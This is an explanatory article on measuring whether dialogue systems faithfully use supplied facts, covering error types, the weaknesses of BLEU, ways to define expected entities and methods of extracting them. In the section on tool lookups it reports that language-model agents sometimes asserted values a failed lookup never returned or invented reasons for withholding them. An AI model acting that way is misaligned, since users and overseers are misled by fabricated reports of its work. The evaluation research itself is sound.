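# Do dialogue systems use the facts they are given? Measuring faithfulness by entity recall

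## What knowledge-grounded dialogue is and how it can misuse facts

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, sort these programs by purpose. Task-oriented systems do a defined job, such as booking a flight, and need facts such as timetables to do it. Open-domain systems chat about whatever the user likes, and their builders mainly want to keep people engaged. Most open-domain systems of that period had only learned to imitate large collections of human conversation. They could not talk effectively about the user's surroundings, and researchers began to connect them to outside knowledge too.

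In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system should base its replies on facts it is given. These facts make up the *knowledge base*, and a reply is *faithful* when it agrees with them. Small departures from them can cause the user considerable trouble. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, gives its lowest rating, 1 out of 3, to an agent that states an invented cost, balance or date as fact.

### Tables, graphs and documents

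The simplest knowledge base is a table. In *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) collected 3,031 conversations between a driver and an in-car assistant about calendars, weather and navigation. Paid volunteers played both parts, and the one playing the assistant had a private table of six or seven rows. In one conversation, the driver asks about an optometrist appointment. The table lists three, so the assistant asks which one. The driver says the one with Alex, and the assistant answers that it is at 4 pm.

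A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl). A dialogue system can use this triple to recommend the book to someone who has just discussed another Dahl book, because the graph links both to their author. *OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) collected 15,673 conversations based on a graph of about 1.2 million triples. At each turn, one speaker received a list of facts one or two links from the topic, chose the ones that fitted most naturally, and wrote a reply using them.

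Documents are the least structured setting, because their facts appear in running prose. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired a curious "apprentice" with a "wizard" who could see passages from Wikipedia. The wizard picked one relevant sentence, or indicated that none was suitable, and then wrote the reply. Given the sentence "Purple is a color intermediate between blue and red", a system might answer that purple is its favourite colour and that it lies between red and blue. Only the second claim can be checked against the source, and this mixture of fact and small talk makes document-based conversation harder to score than conversation based on a table of appointments.

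### One turn from request to reply

Suppose that an in-car assistant has this table:

| Name | Category | Distance | Traffic | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Cafe | coffee | 2 miles | heavy traffic | 14 Dock Street |
| Mill Cafe | coffee | 4 miles | no traffic | 9 Mill Lane |
| Corner Pizza | pizza | 1 mile | no traffic | 30 Hill Road |

The driver asks for a coffee shop with no traffic on the way and for its address. *When the Database Fails* (2026), a study of booking assistants built on large language models, divides such a turn into three steps: extracting what the user wants, querying the database, and writing a reply from the result. The system can lose a fact at any of these steps.

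The system should extract two conditions (coffee and no traffic) and one thing to report (the address). If it drops the traffic condition, the nearest match is Harbour Cafe, and the driver ends up in a jam even if every later step works.

The query should then return one row, Mill Cafe. In real deployments it may return nothing, return records from the wrong domain, or fail with a server error, and the system must still write something. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10–25% of such cases, depending on the prompt, language-model agents asserted a value that the lookup had not returned or made up a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the lookup's response flagged the failure, and agents that received an explicit failure notice reported it honestly.

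Documents have no columns to match, so the system must search them and then choose a sentence. The best model that Dinan and colleagues tested chose the same sentence as the human wizard in about a quarter of turns. This somewhat understates the model's performance, since another sentence may serve equally well. Still, a poor choice affects the reply. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, gave the early language model GPT-2 either the sentence the wizard chose or one from an automatic search. With the largest model and the same method of choosing words, raters found made-up information in 3.2% of replies based on the wizard's sentence and 27.0% of those based on the search result. Each condition had only about fifty replies and the raters agreed weakly, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

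Writing comes last. Here the system has the right row and can still spoil it.

### Omission, distortion and invention

Here are four replies to the driver:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Mill Cafe serves coffee, there is no traffic, and the address is 9 Mill Lane. | complete |
| Mill Cafe serves coffee, and there is no traffic. | omission |
| Mill Cafe serves coffee, there is no traffic, and the address is 14 Dock Street. | distortion |
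| Bluebird Cafe serves coffee, there is no traffic, and the address is 22 Elm Road. | invention |

These errors concern *entities*, the specific names and values that a reader can check against the table. An omission leaves out an entity that the user needs. A distortion alters an entity or attaches a real one to the wrong thing. For example, 14 Dock Street is in the table, but it belongs to Harbour Cafe. An invention adds an entity that the table does not contain. Distortions and inventions can be hard to tell apart. "8 Mill Lane" is not in the table, but it counts as a distortion because it is recognisably an altered copy of an entry that is. Bluebird Cafe does not correspond to any entry, so it is an invention.

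Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Neural Path Hunter*, for replies based on a knowledge graph. A hallucination is *extrinsic* if the reply introduces something the graph does not support, and *intrinsic* if it connects the graph's own entities wrongly. They had people judge 1,500 replies from a GPT-2 system. Depending on how the system picked its words, 18–28% of replies contained only the extrinsic kind and 2–7% only the intrinsic kind. In one reply, the system credited Roald Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. The extrinsic kind may be more common partly because of the training data, as the same study found that 54.8% of the human replies in *OpenDialKG* mention entities that neither the conversation nor the nearby graph supports.

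Some errors can be detected only by reading the whole conversation. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) give an example in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (task-oriented dialogues), using a table that lists two Spanish restaurants and a Lebanese one called Beirut. The system says there are three Spanish restaurants, an error that can be found only by counting the rows because no cell contains the total. It then offers Beirut to a user who has asked for cheap Spanish food. The table does list Beirut as cheap and Lebanese, so the sentence is accurate on its own, but the system has answered from the wrong row.

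Definitions of faithfulness tend to miss omissions. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo et al., 2022) defines a reply as faithful when some non-empty part of the supplied knowledge entails it, meaning that the reply must be true if those facts are. "Mill Cafe serves coffee, and there is no traffic" meets this definition even though it doesn't give the driver an address. A checker therefore has to look for missing facts separately, as recent ones do. The checker in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) is prompted to list factual errors and, separately, key results that the user needed but the message left out. *SimXAI* (2026), which concerns assistants that explain other models' predictions, uses a single definition that requires a reply to preserve the information a tool returned and add no unsupported claims.

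### Faithful replies can be false, and true ones unfaithful

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the supplied facts, even when those facts are wrong. If Mill Cafe moved last week and nobody updated the table, "9 Mill Lane" is faithful but false. If the assistant adds, correctly, that the cafe has a garden, that remark is still unfaithful when nothing in the table supports it. Santhanam and colleagues call replies that match the provided knowledge *factually consistent* and replies that match the world *factually correct*.

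People make claims that their source doesn't support as readily as programs do. In a *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversation about surfing, the human wizard had an encyclopedia sentence defining the sport and wrote, "I absolutely love to surf". That may have been true, but the sentence did not support it. When Dziri and colleagues audited the wizards' replies for *FaithDial*, they judged only 20.9% of them faithful. A system trained on such conversations also learns to make unsupported claims.

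Papers define "hallucination" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the word for both failures, which it calls factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses two problems with different remedies. They reserve the word for output that conflicts with a model's input or its training data, so a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. They also use "extrinsic" for output that conflicts with the training data, while *Neural Path Hunter* uses it for output that is absent from the graph.

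An unsupported answer that happens to be right may matter little in a general chatbot, but Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) argue in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* that it does matter in an assistant that a company has installed to answer from its own documents. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a document store and writing an answer from what turns up. They count any answer without support in the documents as a violation, even if it is true. Their test set included 18 questions whose answers were verifiably missing from the documents, and they asked each system every question three times. Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33. OpenAI's answered in 12, and the product from the researchers' own company answered in 9.

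Eighteen questions is a small sample and the authors have a commercial interest, but their argument holds up. For both the 33 right answers and the 20 wrong ones, the system drew on its *model memory*, what it had learned in training, when it should have declined to answer. That memory often contains public facts but not a private price list or last week's timetable, so when asked about those, the system confidently makes up an answer.

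### Why fluency and word overlap hide the errors

"The address is 14 Dock Street" is as good an English sentence as "the address is 9 Mill Lane". A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, and any street address fits that position. The driver cannot see the table, so he or she cannot tell which address is correct. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, collected errors of this kind from document-based systems. One system wrote that coffee is "very acidic" where its source had "slightly acidic". Another reply stated that French cuisine influenced Italian cuisine, reversing the claim in its source.

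Human ratings of style do not reliably catch this either. Eric and colleagues asked people to score three systems' replies from 1 to 5. The system that filled in hand-written templates was rated the most correct (3.96) and the least humanlike (3.28). One that copied words from the conversation was rated the most humanlike (3.56) and the least correct (3.52). The margins are small, but ranking the three systems by correctness gives the exact reverse of ranking them by humanlikeness.

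Automatic scores might seem a way out, and for years the usual one was BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. It compares a reply with a reference reply written by a person. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, set out the formula, which in its common four-word version with equal weights comes to

BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

Here Pₙ is the share of the reply's runs of *n* consecutive words that also occur in the reference, and *b* is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. Take the complete cafe reply as the reference. It has 15 words. Changing "9 Mill Lane" to "8 Mill Lane" spoils one of 15 single words, two of 14 pairs, three of 13 triples and three of 12 runs of four. The score is (14/15 × 12/14 × 10/13 × 9/12)^¼, or 0.82. Other changes give:

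| Reply compared with the reference | Right for the driver? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "has coffee" in place of "serves coffee" | yes | 0.82 |
| "8 Mill Lane" in place of "9 Mill Lane" | no | 0.82 |
| "14 Dock Street" in place of "9 Mill Lane" | no | 0.78 |
| "You can get coffee at Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane, with no traffic on the way." | yes | 0 |

A harmless synonym lowers the BLEU score exactly as much as a wrong house number. A correct paraphrase scores zero if it shares no run of four words with the reference, though some versions of BLEU smooth the zero into a low score. Researchers normally pool the counts of matching word sequences over a whole test set. If 99 other replies of the same length match their references perfectly, one wrong house number lowers the score from 1 to 0.998.

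The published results fit this arithmetic. In the in-car data, the best system of Eric and colleagues nearly matched people answering the same drivers on BLEU (13.2 against 13.5, on a scale of 100). It scored well below them, 48.0 against 60.7, on entity F1, which rewards a reply for including the entities that belong and leaving out those that do not. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which between 5% and 25% of replies were inconsistent with their source, and checked whether each metric ranked the systems as human judges did. Their own metric, which checks a reply by generating questions from it and answering them from the source, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the judges. BLEU had a correlation of 0.31, with an interval from −0.7 to 1. The test compared replies with the source sentence instead of a reference reply, which puts BLEU at a greater disadvantage than ordinary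 use does.

Eric and colleagues defend using BLEU for task-oriented systems by citing evidence that word-overlap scores follow human judgement better there than in open chat, presumably because there are fewer sensible ways to state an appointment time. But even in a narrow domain, BLEU gives an address no more weight than the words around it, although the address matters most to the driver.

A useful evaluation therefore asks how many of the names, addresses, times and prices that belong in a reply appear there intact when the dialogue system receives the facts it needs, and which kinds it loses. This question is narrower than how closely the reply resembles a model answer. *Entity recall*, the share of the needed entities that the reply contains, is the most direct measure of this.

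## Deciding which entities a reply should contain

Before scoring entity recall, an evaluator fixes the *expected set*, the list of entities that a reply should contain. Researchers have drawn this set from four sources: a person's reply to the same turn, a fact that someone linked to the turn, the values that the user asked for, and every row that matches the request. These sources often give different sets, so the same reply can get very different scores.

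### Four expected sets for one request

The driver in the cafe example asks for a coffee shop with no traffic on the way, and for its address. Only Mill Cafe fits. Suppose a person with the same table answers, "Mill Cafe serves coffee, there is no traffic, and the address is 9 Mill Lane," and an annotator has linked the turn to the triple (Mill Cafe, address, 9 Mill Lane). The evaluator hides the last part of the triple and checks whether the reply supplies it.

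Reply A, "Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane", gives the driver everything they asked for. Reply B, "Mill Cafe serves coffee, and there is no traffic", leaves out the address.

| Source | Expected set | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's reply | Mill Cafe, coffee, no traffic, 9 Mill Lane | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Annotated fact | 9 Mill Lane | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Requested values | Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane | 2/2 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
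| Matching rows | Mill Cafe, coffee, 4 miles, no traffic, 9 Mill Lane | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% |

Reply B scores higher than reply A against both the person's reply and the matching row, although it is the one that fails to help the driver. It scores higher because it repeats the driver's conditions, which both sets of entities contain.

### The entities in a person's reply

Most dialogue datasets already contain a person's reply to every turn, so this expected set requires no extra data collection. It also reflects the person's judgement about what to mention. If the person warns the driver about a road block that the driver did not ask about, the expected set includes the road block.

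Eric and colleagues took the expected entities for their in-car assistant from human-written conversations. They recruited 241 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker added one line to a conversation at a time, and those playing the driver worked from a goal, such as finding out the temperature in San Mateo over the next two days. The conversations covered scheduling (1,034), navigation (1,000) and weather (997). The researchers held back 304 conversations for testing, and the entities in each assistant line of these conversations became the expected set for that turn. They pooled all the replies and calculated entity F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, using one standard label for each entity (its canonical form).

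They then asked a separate group of workers to write the assistant's lines for the same test conversations and scored these people as if they were a system:

| Entity F1 | Second group of people | Best system | System without the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 60.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| Scheduling | 64.3 | 62.9 | 28.1 |
| Weather | 61.6 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Navigation | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.4 |

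Even people who had the right table scored far below 100. Some of them may have been careless, but two careful people can score just as low against each other. Suppose a second person answers the driver, "Mill Cafe is 4 miles away, at 9 Mill Lane." This reply has three entities, the first person's has four, and they share two. The entity F1 between them is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 57%, although both replies are faithful and answer the question.

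Navigation may have the lowest score because there are more facts to choose from. Each place has a name, a category, a distance, an address and a traffic report, and a reply rarely includes all five. In one conversation from the study, a driver asked for the nearest parking garage within 4 miles that had no traffic. The reply gave the garage's name, address and distance but not the traffic, so the driver had to ask about it.

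One system had access to the conversation but not the table, yet it scored 50.1 on weather, higher than the best system overall. Weather replies tend to repeat the city and day the driver has just named, so a system can probably get much of the score without looking anything up. Something similar may happen in scheduling, where about half the conversations did not need the table. Some drivers, for example, only asked the assistant to set a reminder for 3 pm.

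People also disagree about when to give facts. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Saley, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks whether any restaurants in town serve proper British food. The table lists six. The person playing the assistant said there were quite a few and asked which part of town the user would be dining in. The language model GPT-4 named two, with addresses and postcodes, and offered more. MAKER, a system trained on such conversations, replied that there were none.

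The person's reply names no restaurant, so the expected set contains none. Every restaurant and address that GPT-4 listed therefore lowers its precision, while MAKER's false answer cannot lower its recall, because there is no expected restaurant for it to miss. Saley and colleagues regard GPT-4's reply as a real fault, since long lists are hard to take in, especially while driving. That is a fair complaint about style, but a reader who sees only the entity score would think GPT-4 got the facts wrong.

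Their own method shows how much of the score depends on guessing what a person would mention. They trained small models to predict which kinds of entity the person's reply would contain, how long it would be and whether it would end the conversation, and gave these predictions to ChatGPT as instructions. On MultiWOZ, a large set of conversations between tourists and an information desk, this raised entity F1 from 40.2 to 53.0. Without the predictions, ChatGPT's replies averaged 2.92 entities, compared with 1.49 in the human replies.

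They also had two annotators rate replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the conversation and the table. The GPT-4 version of their system scored 4.68 and the human replies 4.62, even though the system's entity F1 against those replies was only 55.0. MAKER had almost the same entity F1, 54.7, but the annotators gave it 4.38. Two systems can therefore match one person's choice of entities about equally well and still differ in ways that readers notice.

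### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

Eric and colleagues are right that the 60.7 in effect measures agreement between annotators. But their claim that it sets "a human upper bound on model performance" does not follow from this.

Suppose two garages would suit a driver, and 70% of workers would name the nearer one while 30% would name the other. Two workers picked at random then agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A system that always names the nearer garage agrees with a random worker 70% of the time. To do this, the system only has to learn the popular choice, and it has a good chance of doing so from 2,425 training conversations, whereas a new worker sees only the current conversation.

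Later systems passed the supposed limit of 60.7. Saley and colleagues report an entity F1 of 71.3 for MAKER on the in-car data and 73.0 for their own system with GPT-4. The comparison is rough because later papers usually match entities as plain text instead of canonical forms. Scores above 70 mean that these systems predict which entities a worker will mention better than another worker does, but not that they handle the table more accurately than people, since the second group's disagreements may have involved no errors.

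The human figure is still useful for interpreting scores. Judged against it, a system at 55 on this scale may be making few mistakes, and a gain of a few points near 60 may come from imitating style.

### A fact or a plan fixed in advance

*OpenDialKG* labels a turn with the fact the speaker chose from the graph. The expected entities therefore come from a specific triple, regardless of how the speaker worded the reply or what else they said.

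The label still records only one of the many entities the speaker could have mentioned. Moon and colleagues built a system that proposes the next entity to mention from a graph of about 100,000 entities. Its first proposal matched the speaker's choice in 13.2% of cases, and one of its first 25 matched in 62.2%. Some of the misses were surely poor proposals, but others may have been good ones that the speaker happened not to pick.

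In an example from *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Kang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), a user asks about the actor Adam Brown, and a person replies that he was in *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*. Kang and colleagues' system named the other two *Hobbit* films. The graph lists him in all three, yet the system's reply would score zero against the film the person chose. The labels are also incomplete, as 51% of the data they used had no annotated fact.

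Giving the model the fact for the coming reply removes most of this difficulty, because the model no longer has to guess which fact the speaker preferred. If it names a different film, it has ignored its instructions. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) kept only the turns that had a fact, about 37,000 of them. The experiment gave a language model the conversation and the triple for the coming reply, then checked whether the reply contained the triple's last entity. Six models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters scored F1 values from 76 to 87. The method reports F1 only where its extractor finds an answer in the reply, so these figures may leave out some replies that omit the fact entirely.

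Older task-oriented systems had something similar built in. A planning component chose what to say and passed on a *dialogue act*, a formal instruction such as inform(name = Mill Cafe, address = 9 Mill Lane). Another component put it into words. Each item in the act is a *slot*, and Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, defined the slot error rate as

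slot error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) / slots in the dialogue act

For the act above, reply A has no errors. Reply B lacks the address and adds the category and the traffic report, so its rate is (1 + 2) / 2, or 150%. The measure suits a component that only has to put a given plan into words. Wen and colleagues' best system had a rate of 0.46% on restaurant information for San Francisco. Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) found in *MultiWOZ* that the same kind of network had a rate of 4.4% on their restaurant conversations, where many replies combine several acts.

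*Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) divides slot errors into missing, added and wrong-valued slots, which correspond roughly to omissions, inventions and distortions. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and found no added or wrong-valued slots, so omission was the main problem. Their manual counts agreed closely with the automatic ones.

Wen and colleagues computed the slot error rate by exact matching, which fails for yes/no slots ("does not allow children") and for slots where the user has no preference. More seriously, the slot error rate doesn't measure whether the plan is right. If the planner picks Harbour Cafe and the reply states that choice faithfully, the error rate is zero even if the route there is full of traffic. A language model that writes its reply straight from the conversation and the table also has no separate plan to check against.

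### The values the user asked for

An evaluator can instead work from the request. The evaluator separates the conditions (coffee, no traffic) from what the user wants to know (which cafe, and its address), finds the row that meets the conditions, and reads off the values. This set of entities doesn't require a human reply and is easy to recalculate if the table changes, whereas an old human reply would still contain the old address.

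The evaluator has to interpret the request correctly, and the set leaves out useful remarks the user didn't ask for, such as a warning about a road block. The set is also of little use in open chat, where a user may ask for nothing in particular.

Two measures that Budzianowski and colleagues introduced with MultiWOZ use the same idea over a whole conversation. Their dataset has 10,438 conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and four other domains, and each comes with a written goal for the user. The goal contains *informable* slots, which narrow the search, such as area and price range. It also contains *requestable* slots, which the user wants to find out, such as a phone number. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, set out how the scores work:

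- The **inform rate** is the share of conversations in which the last item offered in each domain satisfies the user's conditions.
- The **success rate** is the share in which the system also mentions every requestable slot in the goal.

The gap between how often a system offers a suitable entity and how often it supplies all the requested details is a rough measure of omission. Budzianowski and colleagues tested a system that received a correct record of the user's wishes at every turn. On an older set of restaurant conversations, it offered a suitable restaurant in 99.6% of cases but supplied all the requested details in only 73.8%. On MultiWOZ, the figures were 71.3% and 61.0%.

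*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) counts a conversation as successful only if recall of the requested information is 1 and every booking meets the user's conditions, so omitting one requested phone number makes it fail.

The standard MultiWOZ scores are lenient in another way, because the scripts compute them on replies whose values have been replaced with placeholders. "Mill Cafe, at 14 Dock Street" becomes "[name], at [address]", so a reply that gives the wrong address still counts as a success.

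The scripts also have to infer which item a placeholder refers to. Suppose the system drops the traffic condition and offers a coffee shop. The script searches the table for coffee shops, finds Harbour Cafe and Mill Cafe, and picks one at random, so the system passes half the time. Nekvinda and Dušek found that some research groups used other rules. Under one, the offer passes if at least one matching row is right, so this system would always pass. Under another, every matching row must be right, so it would always fail. Nekvinda and Dušek compared 13 systems and concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable.

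### Every matching row

The last source treats every entity that fits the request as a possible answer. This solves the problem of the *Hobbit* films if the reply needs to contain only one of them.

Kang and colleagues built a test on this principle. They find the relation in the graph that links an entity in the user's message to one in the human reply, then list every entity that has the same relation to the first. For Adam Brown, the list contains all his films. A simple version of the test passes any reply that contains at least one entity from the list, and 85.8% of the human replies pass. The rest may fail partly because exact matching misses shortened names.

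Kang and colleagues also calculated entity F1 against all the listed entities, so a reply had to cover the whole list to get a perfect score. The same human replies scored 29.1 and their best system scored 23.0. This gap of 6 points compares with 30 on the simple measure, where the system passed 55.8% of the time. Under the whole-list measure, a reply that recommends one of an author's ten books has a recall of 10%, however sensible the recommendation.

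A reply should have to include every row only when the user wants every row, as in "Which appointments do I have on Thursday?" Otherwise, this requirement rewards replies that recite rows the user doesn't need. Accepting any single entity is too lenient, because a reply that names Mill Cafe would pass even if it left out the address.

### Recent ways of handling several valid replies

Work from 2026 has mostly stopped treating one recorded reply as the only right one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, scores each answer in two ways. The strict score checks it against one randomly chosen meaning of the question. The lenient score accepts a correct answer to any possible meaning, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. They note that the strict score may be unfair, because a real user could see that the answer was about something else and ask again.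 Reporting both scores shows how much the result depends on the choice of meaning.

Gao and Choi (2026), in *Building Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems via Instruction Guidance without Annotated Data*, compare whole conversations instead of single turns. A language model plays the user and answers "I don't know" unless the system asks for a specific piece of information. The system continues from its own earlier replies, whereas the usual test supplies the recorded ones. Another program then extracts the slots and values from the finished conversation, so it doesn't matter whether the system gave the address in its second turn or its fourth, or whether it asked about price first.

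Two systems trained on MultiWOZ supplied about 37% of the requested details given in the recorded conversation. Google's Gemma 4, without training on MultiWOZ, supplied 76%. Gao and Choi say that inconsistent labels in MultiWOZ make all the scores lower than they should be. Recall is also still measured against the recorded conversation, so a detail that the original assistant never gave cannot count towards it.

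A third approach is to avoid questions that have many answers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) calls the problem "dialogue multiplicity" and argues that it mainly affects matters of opinion, such as who makes the best Caesar salad. The paper instead uses task-oriented conversations, such as how to make a Caesar salad, and people label content, reasonableness and style separately. Separate labels are a good idea because a reply can then be rated reasonable without resembling the reference. But task-oriented questions can also have many answers. There is more than one way to make a Caesar salad, and the in-car conversations were task-oriented too, yet two groups of people still chose noticeably different entities.

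### A rule for choosing

An entity belongs in the expected set if the user would have to ask again without it. In a task-oriented conversation, this usually means the name of the item and the values the user asked for.

| Situation | Expected set |
|---|---|
| One row fits the request | its name and the requested values |
| Several rows fit and the user needs one | a separate set for each row |
| The user wants every match | the names and requested values from all matching rows |
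| The user makes no specific request | the fact that the system receives for that turn |
| No row fits | empty |

When there are several acceptable sets E₁, E₂ and so on, the evaluator compares the reply's entities R with each one and keeps the best result:

recall = the largest value of |R ∩ Eᵢ| / |Eᵢ|

Here |R ∩ Eᵢ| is the number of entities the reply shares with set Eᵢ, and |Eᵢ| is the size of that set. Suppose the driver drops the traffic condition and asks only for a coffee shop and its address. The acceptable sets are {Harbour Cafe, 14 Dock Street} and {Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane}. "Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane" scores 100%. It would score 50% against the two sets combined, and zero against a person's reply that recommended Harbour Cafe. "Mill Cafe, at 14 Dock Street" scores 50% because it contains only one of the two entities in each set.

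The entities in one person's reply are a reasonable fallback when there is no request and no record of which fact the system received. It is better to collect replies from several people, treat the entities in each as an acceptable set, and publish how much the replies agree next to the system's score.

If the system sensibly asks which part of town the user prefers, the evaluator should wait and score the requested values over the whole conversation. If no row fits the request, recall is undefined because its denominator is zero, so the evaluator should leave that turn out of the recall figure and check instead whether the reply tells the user that nothing fits.

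## Finding entities in the reply and matching them to the knowledge base

Because a reply is running text and the expected set is a list, an evaluator needs an *extractor* to compare them. This program finds each *mention* (the words in a reply that refer to an entity) and matches it to a record in the knowledge base. The extractor's mistakes affect the score. If it overlooks an address, for example, the evaluator counts the address as missing even though the dialogue system included it.

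### Searching for listed values

The simplest extractor searches the reply for every value in the table. With the cafe table, it makes mistakes like these:

| Words in the reply | What the driver understands | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| "the one on Mill Lane" | Mill Cafe | nothing |
| "four miles" | 4 miles | nothing |
| "both cafes" | Harbour Cafe and Mill Cafe | nothing |
| "14 miles" | a wrong distance | 4 miles |
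| "I can't find Mill Cafe" | no cafe on offer | Mill Cafe |

The first three mistakes lower recall and the last two raise it. Matching only whole words and numbers would fix the "14 miles" error but not the last row, because the name does appear in the reply. The search also finds only entities on its list, so it misses an invented "Bluebird Cafe".

*Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) used a predefined entity list of this kind to score replies on the in-car data. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It suits systems that copy values out of a table, as Mem2Seq does, but it penalizes systems that rephrase them.

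The evaluator also has to decide how to count repeated values. The usual calculation counts each value once, however often it appears. *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs* (2021) gives an example in which a system repeats the date "8th" and loses no precision. Recall has the same problem. If a driver asks about the traffic to Mill Cafe and to Corner Pizza, the right reply contains "no traffic" twice, but a reply that covers only one of the places gets full credit. The paper proposes counting every occurrence.

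### Rules and near matches

Hand-written rules can catch many of the variants that an exact search misses, for example by turning "four" into "4". Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *MedDG*, wrote rules to find 160 standard entities, such as symptoms and medicines, in 17,864 online consultations between Chinese patients and doctors. Eight annotators with consultation experience first labelled 1,000 of these, with two people labelling each one separately and a third settling any differences. The researchers then wrote text patterns that reproduced all these labels. Experts labelled 2,000 randomly chosen utterances for comparison. After the researchers had revised the patterns four times, the program had an accuracy of 96.75% on these utterances.

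This figure may overstate the program's accuracy. If the researchers revised the patterns using the same utterances they used to measure accuracy, the program had an advantage it would not have on new text. The conversations also average 0.56 entities per utterance, so at least 44% of utterances contain none. If the accuracy counts whole utterances, a program that never found anything would be right on all of those. The patterns are based on how human patients and doctors write, and a dialogue system may phrase things differently.

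Another option is to accept near matches. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021) describes a hotel that the labels call "huntingdon marriott" and a system calls "huntingdon marriott hotel". Accepting any value whose spelling was more than 90% similar to the label raised scores by 1–5%. These scores measured how well systems kept track of the user's wishes, not the replies.

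This threshold would be risky for replies. The usual similarity formula divides the number of single-character edits by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. "8 Mill Lane" differs from "9 Mill Lane" by one character in 11, so the similarity is 91% and the wrong address passes. The two hotel names differ by six characters in 25, so the similarity is 76% and the harmless variant fails. A program can allow small differences in words, but it should match digits exactly.

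### Recognising entities and linking them to records

In a more general method, an entity recogniser marks the words that look like a name, time or address, and a linker then chooses the record they refer to. Eric and colleagues prepared the in-car data this way, replacing "20 Main Street" with "Pizza My Heart address".

A recogniser can mark names that are not in the knowledge base, such as Bluebird Cafe. The evaluator should list these unmatched mentions separately, since discarding them would hide invented entities. But the recogniser may mark "Mill Lane" in a warning about roadworks on that street, and the linker may then count it as Mill Cafe's address. The linker also has to choose between rows that share a value. Mill Cafe and Corner Pizza both have no traffic, so only the surrounding words can show which place the reply is describing.

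The linker can also cause errors. Kang and colleagues used a standard recogniser to find entities in conversations, then linked them to their graph by exact match, which has the same problems as a plain search. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that rule-based programs often fail to recognise "RDJ" as Robert Downey Jr.

Linking is harder in conversation because people often refer to things indirectly. *Conversational Entity Linking* (Joko, Balog and colleagues, 2021) labelled references in existing conversations, tested traditional linkers on them, and extended the linkers to suit dialogue. *Personal Entity, Concept, and Named Entity Linking in Conversations* (2022) handles phrases such as "my cars" with a separate component, adapted from methods for working out which earlier words a pronoun refers to. "The one on Mill Lane" needs similar treatment. "Both cafes" is harder because it refers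 to two records and the program must know which rows of the table are cafes.

### Extracting with a question-answering model

An evaluator who knows which fact a reply should contain can look for that fact alone. Kang and colleagues built a measure called KQA (Knowledge-verifying Question Answering) to do this. It takes a triple with one entity hidden, such as (Mill Cafe, address, ?), and gives it to a version of the language model BERT along with the conversation and the reply. BERT picks out the words that fill the gap, and the reply passes if those words are an acceptable answer.

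The researchers trained BERT on about 200,000 examples from *OpenDialKG*. Each example used a triple that linked an entity in the conversation to one in the human reply. To vary the examples, they replaced entities with other plausible ones in both the triple and the reply. The model's F1 on held-out examples was 88.89.

KQA passed 93.3% of human replies, compared with 85.8% for Kang and colleagues' simple text search. KQA may well recognise wordings that the text search misses, but its training examples came from the whole dataset, so BERT may have been trained on some of these replies. KQA was stricter on machine-written replies, passing 51.0% of those from Kang and colleagues' system, compared with 55.8% for the text search.

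Because BERT receives the conversation as well as the reply, it could also take its answer from the conversation. If the driver has already mentioned 9 Mill Lane, BERT might return that address even when the reply leaves it out.

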